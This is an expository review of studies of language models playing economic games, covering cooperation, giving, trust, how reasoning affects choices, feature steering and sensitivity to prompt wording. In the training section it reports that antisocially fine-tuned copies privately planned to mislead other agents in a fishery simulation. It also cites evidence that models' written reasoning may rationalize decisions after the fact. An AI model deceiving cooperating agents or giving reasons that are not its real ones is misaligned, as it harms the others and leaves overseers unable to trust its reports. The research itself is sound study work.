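| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Opus 4.6 cooperated about as often in the last round as in the round before. The article suggests that it may value cooperation in itself, but acknowledges that it may not have applied the usual reasoning about final rounds. A habit of copying the partner would produce the same result. If 60 percent of Opus's partners cooperated in round 9, its usual reactions would make it cooperate about 57 percent of the time in round 10, regardless of the round number. Someone who wants to treat a fair partner fairly would also behave this way, so the last round alone can't distinguish fairness from copying.

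Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 33 of its 61 games in round 9 and in none of them in round 10, which is what one would expect from a player who cooperates only to gain later rewards. GPT-4.1's cooperation fell almost as much. GPT-5 Nano was already cooperating very rarely by round 9, so its rate could fall only slightly.

However, a sudden defection in the last round is not always strategic. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs of the repeated game so that cooperating earned a player more in every round, including the last. Qwen3-32B never defected in the first nine rounds of this version, but it defected in 32 percent of the final rounds, which lost it points. It may have been following a pattern common in texts about the prisoner's dilemma. Gemini 3 Pro's last-round defections could count as good evidence that it cooperated for strategic reasons only if it cooperated in the last round of this version.

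### Contributions that rise instead of falling

In Bin Tareaf's public-goods game, four copies of a model played ten rounds with a marginal return of 0.4. He compared their contributions with typical human levels of about 50 percent in the first round and 15 percent in the last. Eleven of the twelve models completed enough games. Eight of them were within his margin of 10 percentage points in the first round, but none were in the last. Between the first and last rounds, seven models increased their contributions, three kept them the same, and one reduced them. The table gives some examples.

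| Players | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 15% |
| Simulated conditional cooperators | 48% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 15% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 50% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40% | 48% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 50% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 55% | 97% |

In the first round, Qwen3-14B contributed exactly half in every run. People also contribute about half on average, but that average combines free riders, cautious contributors and people who give everything. A model can match it simply by always picking the middle of the range, without resembling any of these groups.

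People's contributions then fall, mainly because most people want to give somewhat less than others do. The simulated conditional cooperators in the table, a simple program that follows a rule of this kind, reproduced the decline that nearly all the language models did not show. A small change in the rule can turn the decline into a rise. If four players start by contributing 10 of their 20 tokens, and each then contributes 8 percent more than the others did in the previous round, they are contributing everything by the tenth round. Gemma-2's average also rose from about 10 tokens to about 20, but Bin Tareaf did not establish what rule produced the rise.

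A researcher who looked only at first-round contributions would therefore conclude that Gemma-2 and people play alike. If she then used Gemma-2 to predict whether a voluntary fund would last ten rounds, she would expect nearly full contributions when people have almost stopped contributing.

The models also responded to punishment differently from people. Bin Tareaf let players spend 1 point to take 3 points from another player, an option that raises contributions in human groups. In four of the nine models with enough data, it significantly lowered final contributions, in one case by 53 percent of the endowment. Contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment. The two that never punished anyone, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, did not change their contributions. Using these models to test how the new rule would affect people would have given the wrong direction for the effect.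 All of the models are small, and a larger one might do better, but matching human contributions in the first round would not be evidence that it does.

### Cooperation and bargaining

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* found that more cooperative models did not demand less when bargaining. In its bargaining game, two players each demand a share of 100 tokens at the same time. Both receive what they asked for if the demands add up to 100 or less, and otherwise neither receives anything. When models played each other, their average demands ranged from 32 to 51 percent. A general tendency to benefit others should make a model both more cooperative and less demanding, so this result suggests that the models' scores don't reflect one such tendency.

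The article concludes that a model that cooperates 70 percent of the time bargains as hard as any other. This is reasonable for the smaller models but uncertain for the larger ones, because the only models that played each other were sixteen mostly smaller ones, and the most cooperative of them, Gemini 3 Flash, cooperated 56.8 percent of the time. The article also reports that Anthropic's models demanded between 32 and 41 percent and that OpenAI's newest models demanded more, which suggests that cooperation and bargaining may be connected at the extremes.

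A model can also show trust in some games but rarely cooperate in others. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated only 19.9 percent of the time, and more often after a partner had defected than after one had cooperated. But it scored 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1 for trusting behavior in the trust games, slightly above the average for Anthropic's models.

OpenAI's models changed in opposite directions in two games. In the experiment by Polachek and colleagues, average ultimatum offers rose from 23 percent for GPT-4 to 45 percent for GPT-5.1. Over roughly the same years, cooperation by OpenAI's smaller models fell almost to zero. The comparison is loose because the models and prompts differ. Still, someone who had seen the results of only one game would probably conclude that OpenAI's models were becoming more prosocial or less so, depending on the game.

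## How reasoning, training and internal features change a model's score

GPT-5 Mini cooperated far less than GPT-4o Mini in the same games, but comparing the two can't show why, because several differences between them could explain the gap. They learned from different text, OpenAI gave them different further training, and only GPT-5 Mini writes out its reasoning before it answers. A researcher learns more by changing one thing about a single model and giving it the same game again. If the score then shifts by more than chance would explain, the change caused the shift.

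Anyone who has a model's files can copy it exactly, retrain the copy and compare the two. Experimenters can change the game people play, as List did by adding an option to take money, but they can't copy a person and change what the copy read growing up. In experiments on models, though, a change often does more than the researcher intended. For example, an instruction to think longer may also suggest what to think about.

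### Thinking before contributing

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, had GPT-4o play a one-shot public-goods game in groups of four. The model could contribute its whole endowment or nothing, and the marginal return was 0.5. When it answered directly, it contributed in 96 of 100 runs. When it first worked through five or six intermediate steps, a technique called chain of thought, cooperation fell by about 60 percent. With 15 steps, it contributed in 33 percent of runs. Asking it to reconsider its first answer had a similar effect.

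The fall is too large to be due to chance, but the steps may have influenced the model's choice as well as giving it time to think. GPT-4o generated them from the original prompt. In one trial, they were to clarify the objective, analyze the consequences of cooperating, analyze those of defecting, compare the two, and "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". The last step makes self-interest the goal, so a model that follows it will defect even if it would otherwise have favored the group. Still, GPT-4o wrote that step itself, so it seems to treat the game as a problem about its own payoff when it has to break the decision down.

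Li and Shirado also compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which are trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. The table gives the score without reasoning, then the score with it.

| Models compared | Average dictator gift | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Contributions to the public good |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 50%, 42% | 95%, 16% | 96%, 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 47%, 30% | 96%, 3% | 100%, 2% |
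| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 49%, 28% | 3%, 0% | 23%, 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off and on | 41%, 32% | 100%, 96% | 99%, 93% |

The Claude row is the best evidence about reasoning itself, because users can switch extended thinking on and off in the same model. Claude's cooperation also changed by far the least among the models that cooperated without reasoning. That group leaves out DeepSeek-V3, which rarely cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma even without explicit reasoning. Cooperation fell more for OpenAI and Google, but those results compare pairs of models that may differ in other ways.

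In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested models in a longer game with sanctions. Seven agents played 15 rounds with 20 tokens each per round. In every round, each agent joined one of two groups and then could contribute to that group's fund, which the program multiplied by 1.6. In one group, members could also spend a token to give another member one token or take three away. An agent would earn 52 tokens per round if everyone contributed everything and nobody punished, and 40 if nobody contributed.

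| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Agents contributing 5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% |

The two o1 models were the main free riders, as the article's title suggests. But o3-mini's average contribution rose across its three effort settings. The agents didn't earn more with more effort. At the high setting they earned about 37 tokens per round, less than if nobody had contributed or punished anyone.

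However, changing the effort setting is a weak way to vary how much a model reasons. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that two models wrote almost the same amount on arithmetic problems at every setting, and concluded that the setting limits the amount of reasoning more than it determines it. The three versions of o3-mini may therefore have differed less in how much they reasoned than their names imply. Reasoning can also be difficult to switch off. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), which compared five recent models, notes that Gemini 3 Flash still reasons a little at its lowest setting.

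### Newer reasoning models

All these results come from models that developers have since replaced. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 in a 20-round prisoner's dilemma. Each player earned 5 points if both cooperated and 3 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 7 and the cooperator 2. Each model played against a computer program that used one of two strategies. The generous strategy always cooperated after the model cooperated, and often did so after the model defected. The extortionate strategy cooperated just often enough to keep the model cooperating while scoring higher than the model.

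The reasoning models of 2026 cooperated in 52 to 57 percent of rounds. Among three older models without built-in reasoning, Claude 3.5 cooperated in 57 percent and GPT-4o in 43 percent. So the newer models were no less cooperative than the older ones in this game. They cooperated in 91 percent of rounds with the generous program but only 18 percent with the extortionate one.

de Melo and colleagues also used a harmony game, in which a player earns more by cooperating whatever the partner does. The older models cooperated only about 60 percent of the time, often because they were trying to match their partner. The newer ones always cooperated. With a reduced thinking budget they still did better than the older models, which suggests that they owed part of the improvement to training and not to the reasoning they wrote out on the day.

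In the last round of the prisoner's dilemma with the generous program, GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the prompt had described the partner as cooperative, and otherwise its choice varied. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated, though defecting would have earned it 7 points instead of 5. It probably hadn't misread the payoffs, since it also chose correctly in every harmony game. As with Opus 4.6, a habit of copying the partner could still explain its choice, but its last move clearly shows that a model can reason well about payoffs and still cooperate.

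None of this isolates the effect of reasoning in a current model, because the two generations differ in training data, size and safety training. De Melo and colleagues say that isolating it would require switching extended thinking on and off in one fixed model, ideally with several levels in between.

### Selfishness or problem-solving?

David Rand and colleagues found that people who decided faster in a public-goods game cooperated more, though researchers dispute what this result means. Li and Shirado report a similar pattern in language models. One interpretation is that a model's quick cooperative answer is only superficial politeness, and that reasoning reveals its actual goals. Another is that the model treats the payoffs in the prompt as a problem to solve, and that reasoning helps it reach the selfish choice that game theory predicts.

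The dictator game helps to separate these interpretations, because keeping the money obviously pays best, even without a chain of thought. If reasoning only helped with the arithmetic, it should greatly reduce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and the public-goods game but leave gifts unchanged. The results for OpenAI and Google are fairly close to this pattern. From GPT-4o to o1, contributions fell by 76 points and gifts by 8. However, gifts fell in all four pairs, and in Claude they fell more than contributions did, so better arithmetic can't be the whole explanation.

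Selfishness doesn't explain the results well either. DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma or the public-goods game, but it gave away 28 percent in the dictator game. In the ultimatum game, the lowest offer it would accept averaged 22 percent, about twice DeepSeek-V3's minimum. In all 100 runs of another game, it paid to punish someone who had treated a third party badly. A selfish player would give nothing, accept any offer and never pay to punish. R1 seems to have learned that defection is the right answer to two famous problems, but it still shares and punishes in games without such a well-known solution.

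A researcher could test the problem-solving interpretation by telling models to maximize the group's total. Longer reasoning should then increase contributions if it helps a model find the choice that serves the stated goal, whereas a model whose reasoning reveals selfishness should still hold back. I suspect most models would contribute more, but experiments that don't state a goal can't settle the question.

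Reading what the model wrote may not settle the matter because, as Ma warned, a model's written reasons may not be its real ones. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) supports this with evidence from a different task, deciding whether to refuse a harmful request. When four reasoning models resumed from the first fifth of their own reasoning, their final decisions hardly varied. The study concludes that the written reasoning largely rationalizes a decision after the fact.

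Even honest reasoning is hard to classify. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) studies tasks in which helping another agent costs nothing. It searched 8,807 passages of private reasoning for phrases that suggest defection. A phrase such as "wait for response" could mean that an agent was stalling or just waiting for a reply, so the study also used a stricter measure that left such phrases out.

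Reasoning can also change a score in ways unrelated to motives. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measured position bias, the tendency to pick an option because of where it appears in the list. A chain of thought made this bias several times stronger in three of four small models and reversed its direction in the fourth, Qwen 3. If "contribute" is always option A and reasoning makes a model favor option B, the model will seem to have become a free rider. Researchers can prevent this by presenting the options in both orders.

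### Training on descriptions of people

Developers can train a model directly on the choices they want, for example by fine-tuning it to follow a chosen utility function. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) took a less direct approach by changing what a model had read about people, then measured how it treated them.

Kumar and colleagues started with 1,625 realistic uses of AI, such as a researcher asking for help with a literature review. A separate model wrote documents about these uses in styles such as a news article, a policy brief or a forum thread. Each document had four matched versions, which described the same task but gave AI users a different main motive. In the prosocial version, most people use AI to help others. In the antisocial version, they use it to deceive and exploit others. In the other two, they pursue legitimate goals of their own or just want to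 finish the task. The researchers then trained separate copies of Qwen3-32B on each version, with about 12,000 documents and three training runs per version.

The copies then played the sender in a trust game with $10 and the usual tripling. When the prompt included nothing about the partner's past, the prosocial copies sent their partner more than the antisocial ones did. Kumar and colleagues trained a second model, OLMo 3.1, in the same way. Its prosocial copies sent $3.40 on average and its antisocial copies sent $1.10, compared with $2.30 before training.

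In Qwen, however, the antisocial copies also sent more than the original model, although their questionnaire answers showed less trust in people. The Harvard students' survey answers also did not match how much they sent.

In other versions, the prompt included ten of the partner's past exchanges. The partner was a person, a regular user of an AI assistant or a random device. The device only set the amount returned, and another participant received the rest.

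| Partner | Partner's record | Sent by prosocial copies | Sent by antisocial copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Generous | $8.60 | $7.30 |
| AI-assistant user | Generous | $8.60 | $3.70 |
| Random device | Generous | $8.90 | $9.00 |
| Person | Exploitative | $4.30 | $0.08 |
| Random device | Exploitative | $5.40 | $7.19 |

The last two rows rule out simple stinginess. An exploitative device returns little, so most of the $7.19, after tripling, ends up with a stranger. The antisocial copies would lose money to a stranger when a device decided how much to return, but sent almost nothing when the stranger decided. Bohnet and Zeckhauser's participants also demanded better odds from a person than from a random draw, though the difference was much smaller.

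Expectations don't explain the amounts either. Kumar and colleagues separately asked the copies how much they would get back if they sent the full $10 to an AI-assistant user with a generous record. Both kinds expected about $15. A sender who believed this and wanted only money would send everything, but the antisocial copies sent $3.70.

The prosocial copies sent nothing when the partner's record showed three exploitative exchanges, but sent $4.30 when it showed ten, including the same three. More evidence that a partner keeps the money is no reason to trust him more, so the length or layout of the record may have affected the choice.

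In a dictator game with tripled gifts, the prosocial copies gave more on average to an AI-assistant user than the antisocial copies did, so some of the gap in sending may reflect generosity rather than trust. But the antisocial copies varied considerably between training runs. Some other results depended on the model. Antisocial OLMo sent more to an exploitative device than to an exploitative person, as Qwen did, but prosocial OLMo sent the device even more than antisocial OLMo did.

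Training also changed behavior outside the games. The antisocial copies attributed bad intentions to 78 percent of harmless requests, compared with at most 2 percent for the other models. In a simulated fishery, five agents had to avoid overfishing for 12 months. Groups made up only of the original model succeeded in all five runs, but all 15 groups with one antisocial copy and four original agents failed. The antisocial copy also privately planned to mislead the others in every run. Training on text about misaligned AI systems or undeserved misfortune did not produce the antisocial copies' beliefs, so a gloomy tone alone doesn't explain these effects.

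Groups made up entirely of prosocial copies lasted the full year in only 6 of 15 runs, worse than the original model. Some of this may be due to damage from the training, which lowered scores on several general tests and sometimes led copies to write document-like text instead of making a move.

The experiment gives good evidence that descriptions of people can cause a model to treat partners differently, but much weaker evidence that a single quantity called trust rose or fell. Kumar and colleagues also trained copies on a second antisocial collection, which left out explicit descriptions of how AI assistants behave. When antisocial documents made up 1 percent of the training text, copies trained on either collection endorsed its view of users equally often, but one set sent $4.38 to an unfamiliar person and the other sent $5.41.

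### Changing the model from inside

Retraining changes many of a model's parameters at once. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to find and change only the parts of one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, that affect how much it gives.

A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers, 32 in this case, and each layer produces a long list of numbers in which many signals overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a second program that rewrites the list as a sum of a few features from a very large dictionary. Some features have a recognizable meaning, which researchers infer from the text that activates them or from the words they make more likely in the answer.

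To find features connected with giving, Zhang and colleagues had the model divide 100 dollars under two system prompts that differed in one word. The model was either "a generous decision maker" or "a selfish decision maker". It gave 49.1 percent in the generous role and 22.1 percent in the selfish one, compared with 46.4 percent when the prompt assigned neither role. For each layer, let δ be the difference between the two lists of numbers, and let dᵢ be the direction that feature i adds to the list. Each feature then gets the score

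Aᵢ = δ · dᵢ,

which is large and positive if the feature points toward the generous role, and large and negative if it points toward the selfish one.

A high score could result from the particular wording of the prompts, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with eight other pairs, which, for example, changed the endowment or replaced "selfish" with "egoistic". They kept only features that ranked high and had the same sign in all nine pairs, and selected the top 2,048, about 0.024 percent of the dictionary. They classified 655 of these by the kind of test question that activated them. About half were relatively more active in questions that call for a quick judgment, and about half in questions that need several steps of reasoning.

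In the first intervention, the researchers kept the prompt fixed and replaced the values of selected features with values from the other role. With the generous prompt, giving the reasoning-related features their selfish values reduced the average gift by 10.3 percentage points. Swapping the quick-judgment features reduced it by 1 point, and swapping a random set of unclassified features reduced it by 0.6. Since the average gifts under the two prompts differed by 27 points, the reasoning-related features account for more than a third of the gap. The small effect of the random set shows that changing just any few hundred features doesn't produce a drop as large as 10.3 points.

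The second intervention, called steering, works without assigning a role. Zhang and colleagues combined the differences in the 655 features into a vector f for each layer, and added a multiple of it to that layer's list h as the model answered:

new h = h + αf.

A positive α moved gifts toward an equal split, and a negative α moved them toward zero. The researchers then used the same vectors in other games without adjusting them. In the trust game, the model sent 43.2 percent of its endowment with α at 1, 16.4 percent without steering, and 2.8 percent with α at −1. Public-goods contributions and ultimatum offers also rose with positive steering and fell with negative steering.

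The effect therefore carried over from the dictator game to other games. People's scores in different games correlate moderately, but a correlation alone can't show that they have a common cause. Here, one change inside the model moved several scores together, which is the most direct evidence so far that a model's choices in these games share a cause.

### What the common cause might be

The vector looks more like a push toward equal division than toward altruism. In the ultimatum game, positive steering also raised the lowest offer that the model would accept as responder. An altruist would accept a lower offer, because rejecting it also takes money from the proposer, whereas someone who insists on equal shares would demand more.

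A simpler possibility is that the vector moves answers away from "nothing" and toward "about half". Zhang and colleagues found that one feature promotes "zero" and "0", another promotes "split" and "50", and others promote "lowest" and "middle". Such a vector would raise gifts, offers, contributions, investments and minimum demands even if the model did not represent another person's welfare, because each of these prompts asks for an amount on the same kind of scale.

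Zhang and colleagues used three puzzles to test whether steering affects numerical answers in general. One asked how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $12 together and the bat costs $10 more than the ball. Steering hardly changed the answers. This is good evidence that the vector doesn't inflate every number, but weaker evidence that it doesn't push answers toward the middle of a range, because each puzzle has one correct answer rather than a range to choose from.

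All the dictator prompts had the model state how much the other player should get. A better test would have it state how much it would keep. Steering toward generosity should then lower the answer, while steering toward larger numbers should raise it. Because an equal split is 50 either way, the test would work best in a game where the steered model gives more than half or where tripled gifts move the equal split away from the middle.

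If the vector passed, Zhang and colleagues would have found a cause of giving, but they would still need to connect it to the model's ordinary choices. They built the vector from the difference between two assigned roles, so it may capture how Llama plays a generous or selfish character. Adding it changes gifts under a neutral prompt, but that doesn't prove that it produces the usual gift of 46.4 percent. To show that the features it captures produce that gift, a researcher would have to suppress them under the neutral prompt and find that most of the gift disappears.

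A disposition also has to appear in situations that differ from the ones used to find it. The four games are similar, since they all use the vocabulary of players, endowments and amounts, and the model answered each with a single number. The case that these features belong to a general tendency to share would be much stronger if their activity under an ordinary prompt predicted how Llama divides a travel budget between two colleagues, and if suppressing them made the division less equal. Even then, the tendency could be either concern for the colleagues or a rule about equal shares, since both could depend on the same features.

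## Whether a model's score survives a change of wording

If a model has a lasting tendency to share, its score should stay about the same when a researcher rewrites the prompt without changing the choices or the payoffs. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) reports how eight models from eight developers, including GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku, played the dictator game. The researchers wrote ten neutral versions of the instructions by hand and ran each one ten times. They also varied the system prompt, the amount and the unit one at a time, with eight settings for each.

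Most of the models usually gave half, whatever the setting. When they didn't, they tended to give more than half, except Qwen 2.5 7B, which more often kept the larger share. Claude and DeepSeek stayed close to an even split, but Gemini and Grok were erratic. Gemini gave far more when the unit was written as "BTC" than as "Bitcoin".

Some of these changes alter the decision itself. A person could reasonably share 10 kilograms of rice, one of the units used, differently from 10 dollars. People also give away a smaller share when the stakes are higher, whereas Gemini gave a larger one. But "BTC" and "Bitcoin" are the same currency, so nobody who cares about the payoffs has a reason to treat them differently. Each model also converted its own long answers into numbers, and mistakes at that step could have added to the differences.

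Short system prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" made little difference, but the long ones from the DeepSeek and Grok chatbots made several models more generous. A score obtained with a one-line system prompt may therefore poorly predict how the same model shares money in a finished product.

### Predicting one wording from others

In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) asked how well a model's choices under some wordings predict its choices under another. They call this portability. They divide a prompt into two parts. The payoff-relevant part, x, includes the endowment, the available choices and the rules that determine each player's payoff. The payoff-irrelevant part, z, is everything else, such as whether a player is called "Employee 47" or "Player A".

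A model's choices are portable if they depend only on x, though they may still vary with the payoffs. If a model gives away half of $250 but nothing out of $2,000, its choices are portable as long as it does this under every wording.

The experiment covered seven tasks. In four, the model played a dictator, a sender in the trust game, a contributor to a public good and an ultimatum proposer. The other three were a choice between two lotteries, a "beauty contest" in which players try to guess a given multiple of the average guess, and games with two options and random payoffs. Each task had 40 alternative wordings, most of which ChatGPT wrote. In one dictator wording, the player receives a performance bonus and may transfer any part of it to "Recipient #27". In another, the money is left over from a research project.

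For each task, the researchers drew the payoffs at random, with dictators' endowments between $250 and $2,000, and sampled several answers for each set of payoffs. They then held out one wording, pooled the answers under a set of other wordings, and fitted a linear regression to the pooled answers to predict the model's choice from the payoffs alone. They fitted a second regression to 70 percent of the answers under the held-out wording, and used both regressions to predict the remaining 30 percent. If the choices are portable, the two regressions should make the same predictions, apart from chance differences between the samples.

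Suppose a model gives half of its endowment under the other wordings but 30 percent under the held-out one. For an endowment of $1,000, the first regression predicts a gift of $500 and the second predicts $300.

### Total variation distance

Dong and colleagues compare the two regressions using the total variation distance. For two probability distributions P and Q, it is half the sum of the differences between the probabilities they give to each outcome:

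TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(i) − Q(i)|.

If a model gives nothing in 20 percent of runs under one wording and in 50 percent under another, and gives half of the money in all other runs, the distance between the two distributions is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no outcome in common.

In the experiment, each outcome pairs a regression's prediction with the model's actual choice. The predictions go into up to 20 bins, from lowest to highest. The actual choices are the same for both regressions, so any distance must come from the predictions.

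In an example with four test answers and two bins, the model gave $0 twice and $500 twice. The regression for the held-out wording made low predictions for both $0 answers and high predictions for both $500 answers. The regression from the other wordings got one answer of each amount wrong.

| Actual gift and prediction | Regression from other wordings | Regression for held-out wording | Difference |
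|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, low | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Nothing, high | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| $500, low | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| $500, high | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The differences add up to 1, and the distance is half that, 0.5. If a researcher grades each pair from 0 to 1 by any rule, replacing one regression with the other can change the average grade by at most 0.5.

### Large distances in the social games

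Across all seven tasks and four models, the mean distance was 0.349. Model averages ranged from 0.308 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.437 for Gemma 3 12B. Llama 3.1 70B averaged 0.328, so it was no more portable than the much smaller 8B model. Written-out reasoning lowered the overall mean from 0.373 to 0.326, but not in every task.

| Task | Mean distance | Change with written-out reasoning |
|---|---|---|
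| Trust game, sender | 0.525 | −0.044 |
| Dictator game | 0.525 | +0.012 |
| Ultimatum game, proposer | 0.480 | +0.093 |
| Public-goods game | 0.464 | −0.067 |
| Beauty contest | about 0.20 | −0.010 |
| Two-option games | about 0.20 | −0.265 |
| Lotteries | 0.052 | −0.048 |

Dong and colleagues suggest that reasoning can either focus a model on the payoffs or strengthen the effect of the story around them. When the models reasoned about lotteries, they nearly always discussed expected value. In the ultimatum game, they mostly discussed fairness, and what seems fair may depend on the story. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) found a similar split in models that operate computer interfaces. With more reasoning, they were less likely to accept a preset option but more susceptible to social influence.

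For the dictator game, the increase of 0.012 is too small to matter much. It also combines opposite changes in different models, since reasoning raised Gemma's distance by 0.121.

### How much do the choices really change?

The distance measure counts any prediction that lands in a different bin, whether it is off by a few dollars or a few hundred. A distance of 0.525 therefore does not by itself show that wording made the dictator scores almost meaningless.

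Suppose a model always gives half of an endowment that ranges from $250 to $2,000. The predicted gifts then range from $125 to $1,000, and each of the 20 bins is about $44 wide. If the regression from the other wordings always predicts $22 too little, which is only 4 percent of the average gift, about half of its predictions land in the wrong bin and the distance is about 0.5. An error of $44 would bring the distance close to 1, so an error of $400 couldn't raise it much further.

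In the article's appendix, Dong and colleagues report a measure that does take the size of errors into account. Using the regression from other wordings raised the typical prediction error by about 3 percent without written-out reasoning and 1 percent with it. They treat this as support for their main result, and it points in the same direction, but the effect is much smaller than the distances suggest.

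The error measure can also understate the effect of wording, because it compares the extra error with all the variation that neither regression can predict. If the typical error is already $200, predictions that are consistently $50 too low raise it only to about $206, an increase of 3 percent.

The appendix also reports a regression that predicts choices from the payoffs. Adding the wording explained a further 7.6 percent of the variation in choices when the model did not write out its reasoning, and 3.4 percent when it did. Even such small percentages could reflect a noticeable change in a score. If a model gave 50 percent of its endowment under half of the dictator game wordings and 40 percent under the rest, the wording would explain about 6 percent of the variation in dollars given, because most of that variation comes from the size of the endowment.

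The contrast between social games and lotteries is less certain than it looks. The lottery task has only two possible choices, so many test answers are the same. If one prediction moves up a bin and another with the same choice moves down, the changes can cancel out. Dictators can give any whole number of dollars, so few answers match exactly and few changes cancel out. Lotteries were still the most portable task on the error measure, but the two-option games did about as badly as the trust game.

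Chance also contributes to these distances, because two regressions fitted to separate samples under the same wording would differ slightly and put some predictions in different bins. The distance between those two regressions would be a useful baseline for the other results. When Dong and colleagues replaced the linear regression with more flexible methods, the average distance rose to as much as 0.611, while the increase in error stayed at about 2 percent. They take this as a sign that flexible methods reveal more dependence on wording, but these methods may instead fit more of the noise in each sample.

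### Stronger models and small changes

The four models in the main comparison were small or old by 2026. Dong and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, which was close to the most portable model in each task. But they tested it only on the lotteries, the beauty contest and the two-option games, so the results don't show whether reasoning models are more portable when they share, trust or contribute.

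Newer models can still be sensitive to a single sentence, at least when they answer without reasoning. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, tested seven models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4. In one game, four players each take up to 30 tokens from a shared resource, and the prompt included a number already filled in as the model's choice. In one condition the number was 26, which is too high for the group and more than a selfish player should take if the others do the same. GPT-5.4 chose 26 with a probability of 0.27 when the next sentence was "This value is pre-selected for you; you can change it if you want," and 0.88 when it was "The value 26 has been pre-filled; you may keep it or choose another."

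Montero-Porras and colleagues conclude that wording matters more than the choice of model. The results of their second game, in which players contribute to a public good, support this conclusion less well. GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 31B practically ignored the suggested contribution under every wording, while the other models often followed it. GPT-5.4 was therefore sensitive to wording in the first game but stable in the second.

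*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports an even larger effect in 82 models, using a story about survival. Everyone who chooses A survives, and those who choose B survive if at least half of all people choose B. When the prompt included the sentence "If you choose option A, you will survive", only 4.3 percent of answers were B. When the prompt left the reader to infer this and mentioned that everyone survives if most people choose B, 68.8 percent were B.

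Wang and Zhang describe B as the cooperative choice, although everyone would also survive if everyone chose A. The models may therefore have missed this fact rather than become more cooperative. The answers with visible reasoning support this explanation, because the share choosing B rose only from 0.3 to 25 percent among them, compared with 5 to 81 percent among the others. But the two sets of answers may come from different models.

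Other rewordings have made little difference. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues retold their public-goods game as a community project, Llama 3.3 70B contributed 94.0 percent of its tokens instead of 93.5. But this was a single run, and the model had almost no room to contribute more. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's ultimatum bargaining hardly changed when another model rewrote the prompts. But those prompts had the proposer play a greedy character, which may have largely determined the offer. In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), changing the order of the options in a coordination game lowered the success rates of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet by only 3 to 6 points.

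People respond to wording too, as the taking games show, but Dong and colleagues have no human results for their 40 wordings, so a distance of 0.525 could be much more than people would produce, or less. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025) compared models with people, though not in social games. People chose a particular option 51 percent of the time without a nudge and 88 percent of the time when it was the default, while GPT-3.5 Turbo went from 33 to 99 percent. The model was more sensitive, but a researcher who saw only its results would probably have underestimated how much people change their choices.

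### Does an aligned model have to be portable?

Dong and colleagues argue that portability is necessary for alignment. A model is aligned here if it makes the choices its evaluator considers best. Suppose the evaluator cares only about the payoff-relevant features x, and for every x there is exactly one best way to choose. An aligned model must then choose the same way in any two prompts with the same x, however they are worded. If a model chooses differently in the two, at least one of its choices falls short of what the evaluator considers best.

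The argument holds only if there is a single best way to choose. An evaluator who cares only about the total payoff considers every gift in an ordinary dictator game equally good, because a gift moves money from one player to the other without changing the total. A model that gives $2 under one wording and $5 under another is not portable, but its choices are equally good by her standard. Dong and colleagues acknowledge this exception.

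The converse of the argument fails because a model can be perfectly portable without doing what an evaluator wants. For example, it might keep all the money under every wording when the evaluator wants equal shares. Even a measured distance of zero doesn't prove that a model is portable. A model might give exactly half in every run under one wording, but everything in half of the runs and nothing in the rest under another. Its average gift is half in both cases, so both regressions would make the same predictions despite the difference in behavior.

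Under this argument, the evaluator also has to decide which features are relevant, and the 40 wordings differ in ways that many people would care about. A performance bonus is earned, while money left over from a project is closer to a windfall, and people give much less of what they have earned. In one trust game wording, a business partner proposes a joint marketing campaign, and in another, a new branch. A sensible owner might invest different amounts in the two, even if the prompt gives the same multiplier. If an evaluator considers such details important, they belong to x, and responding to them is not a failure of alignment.

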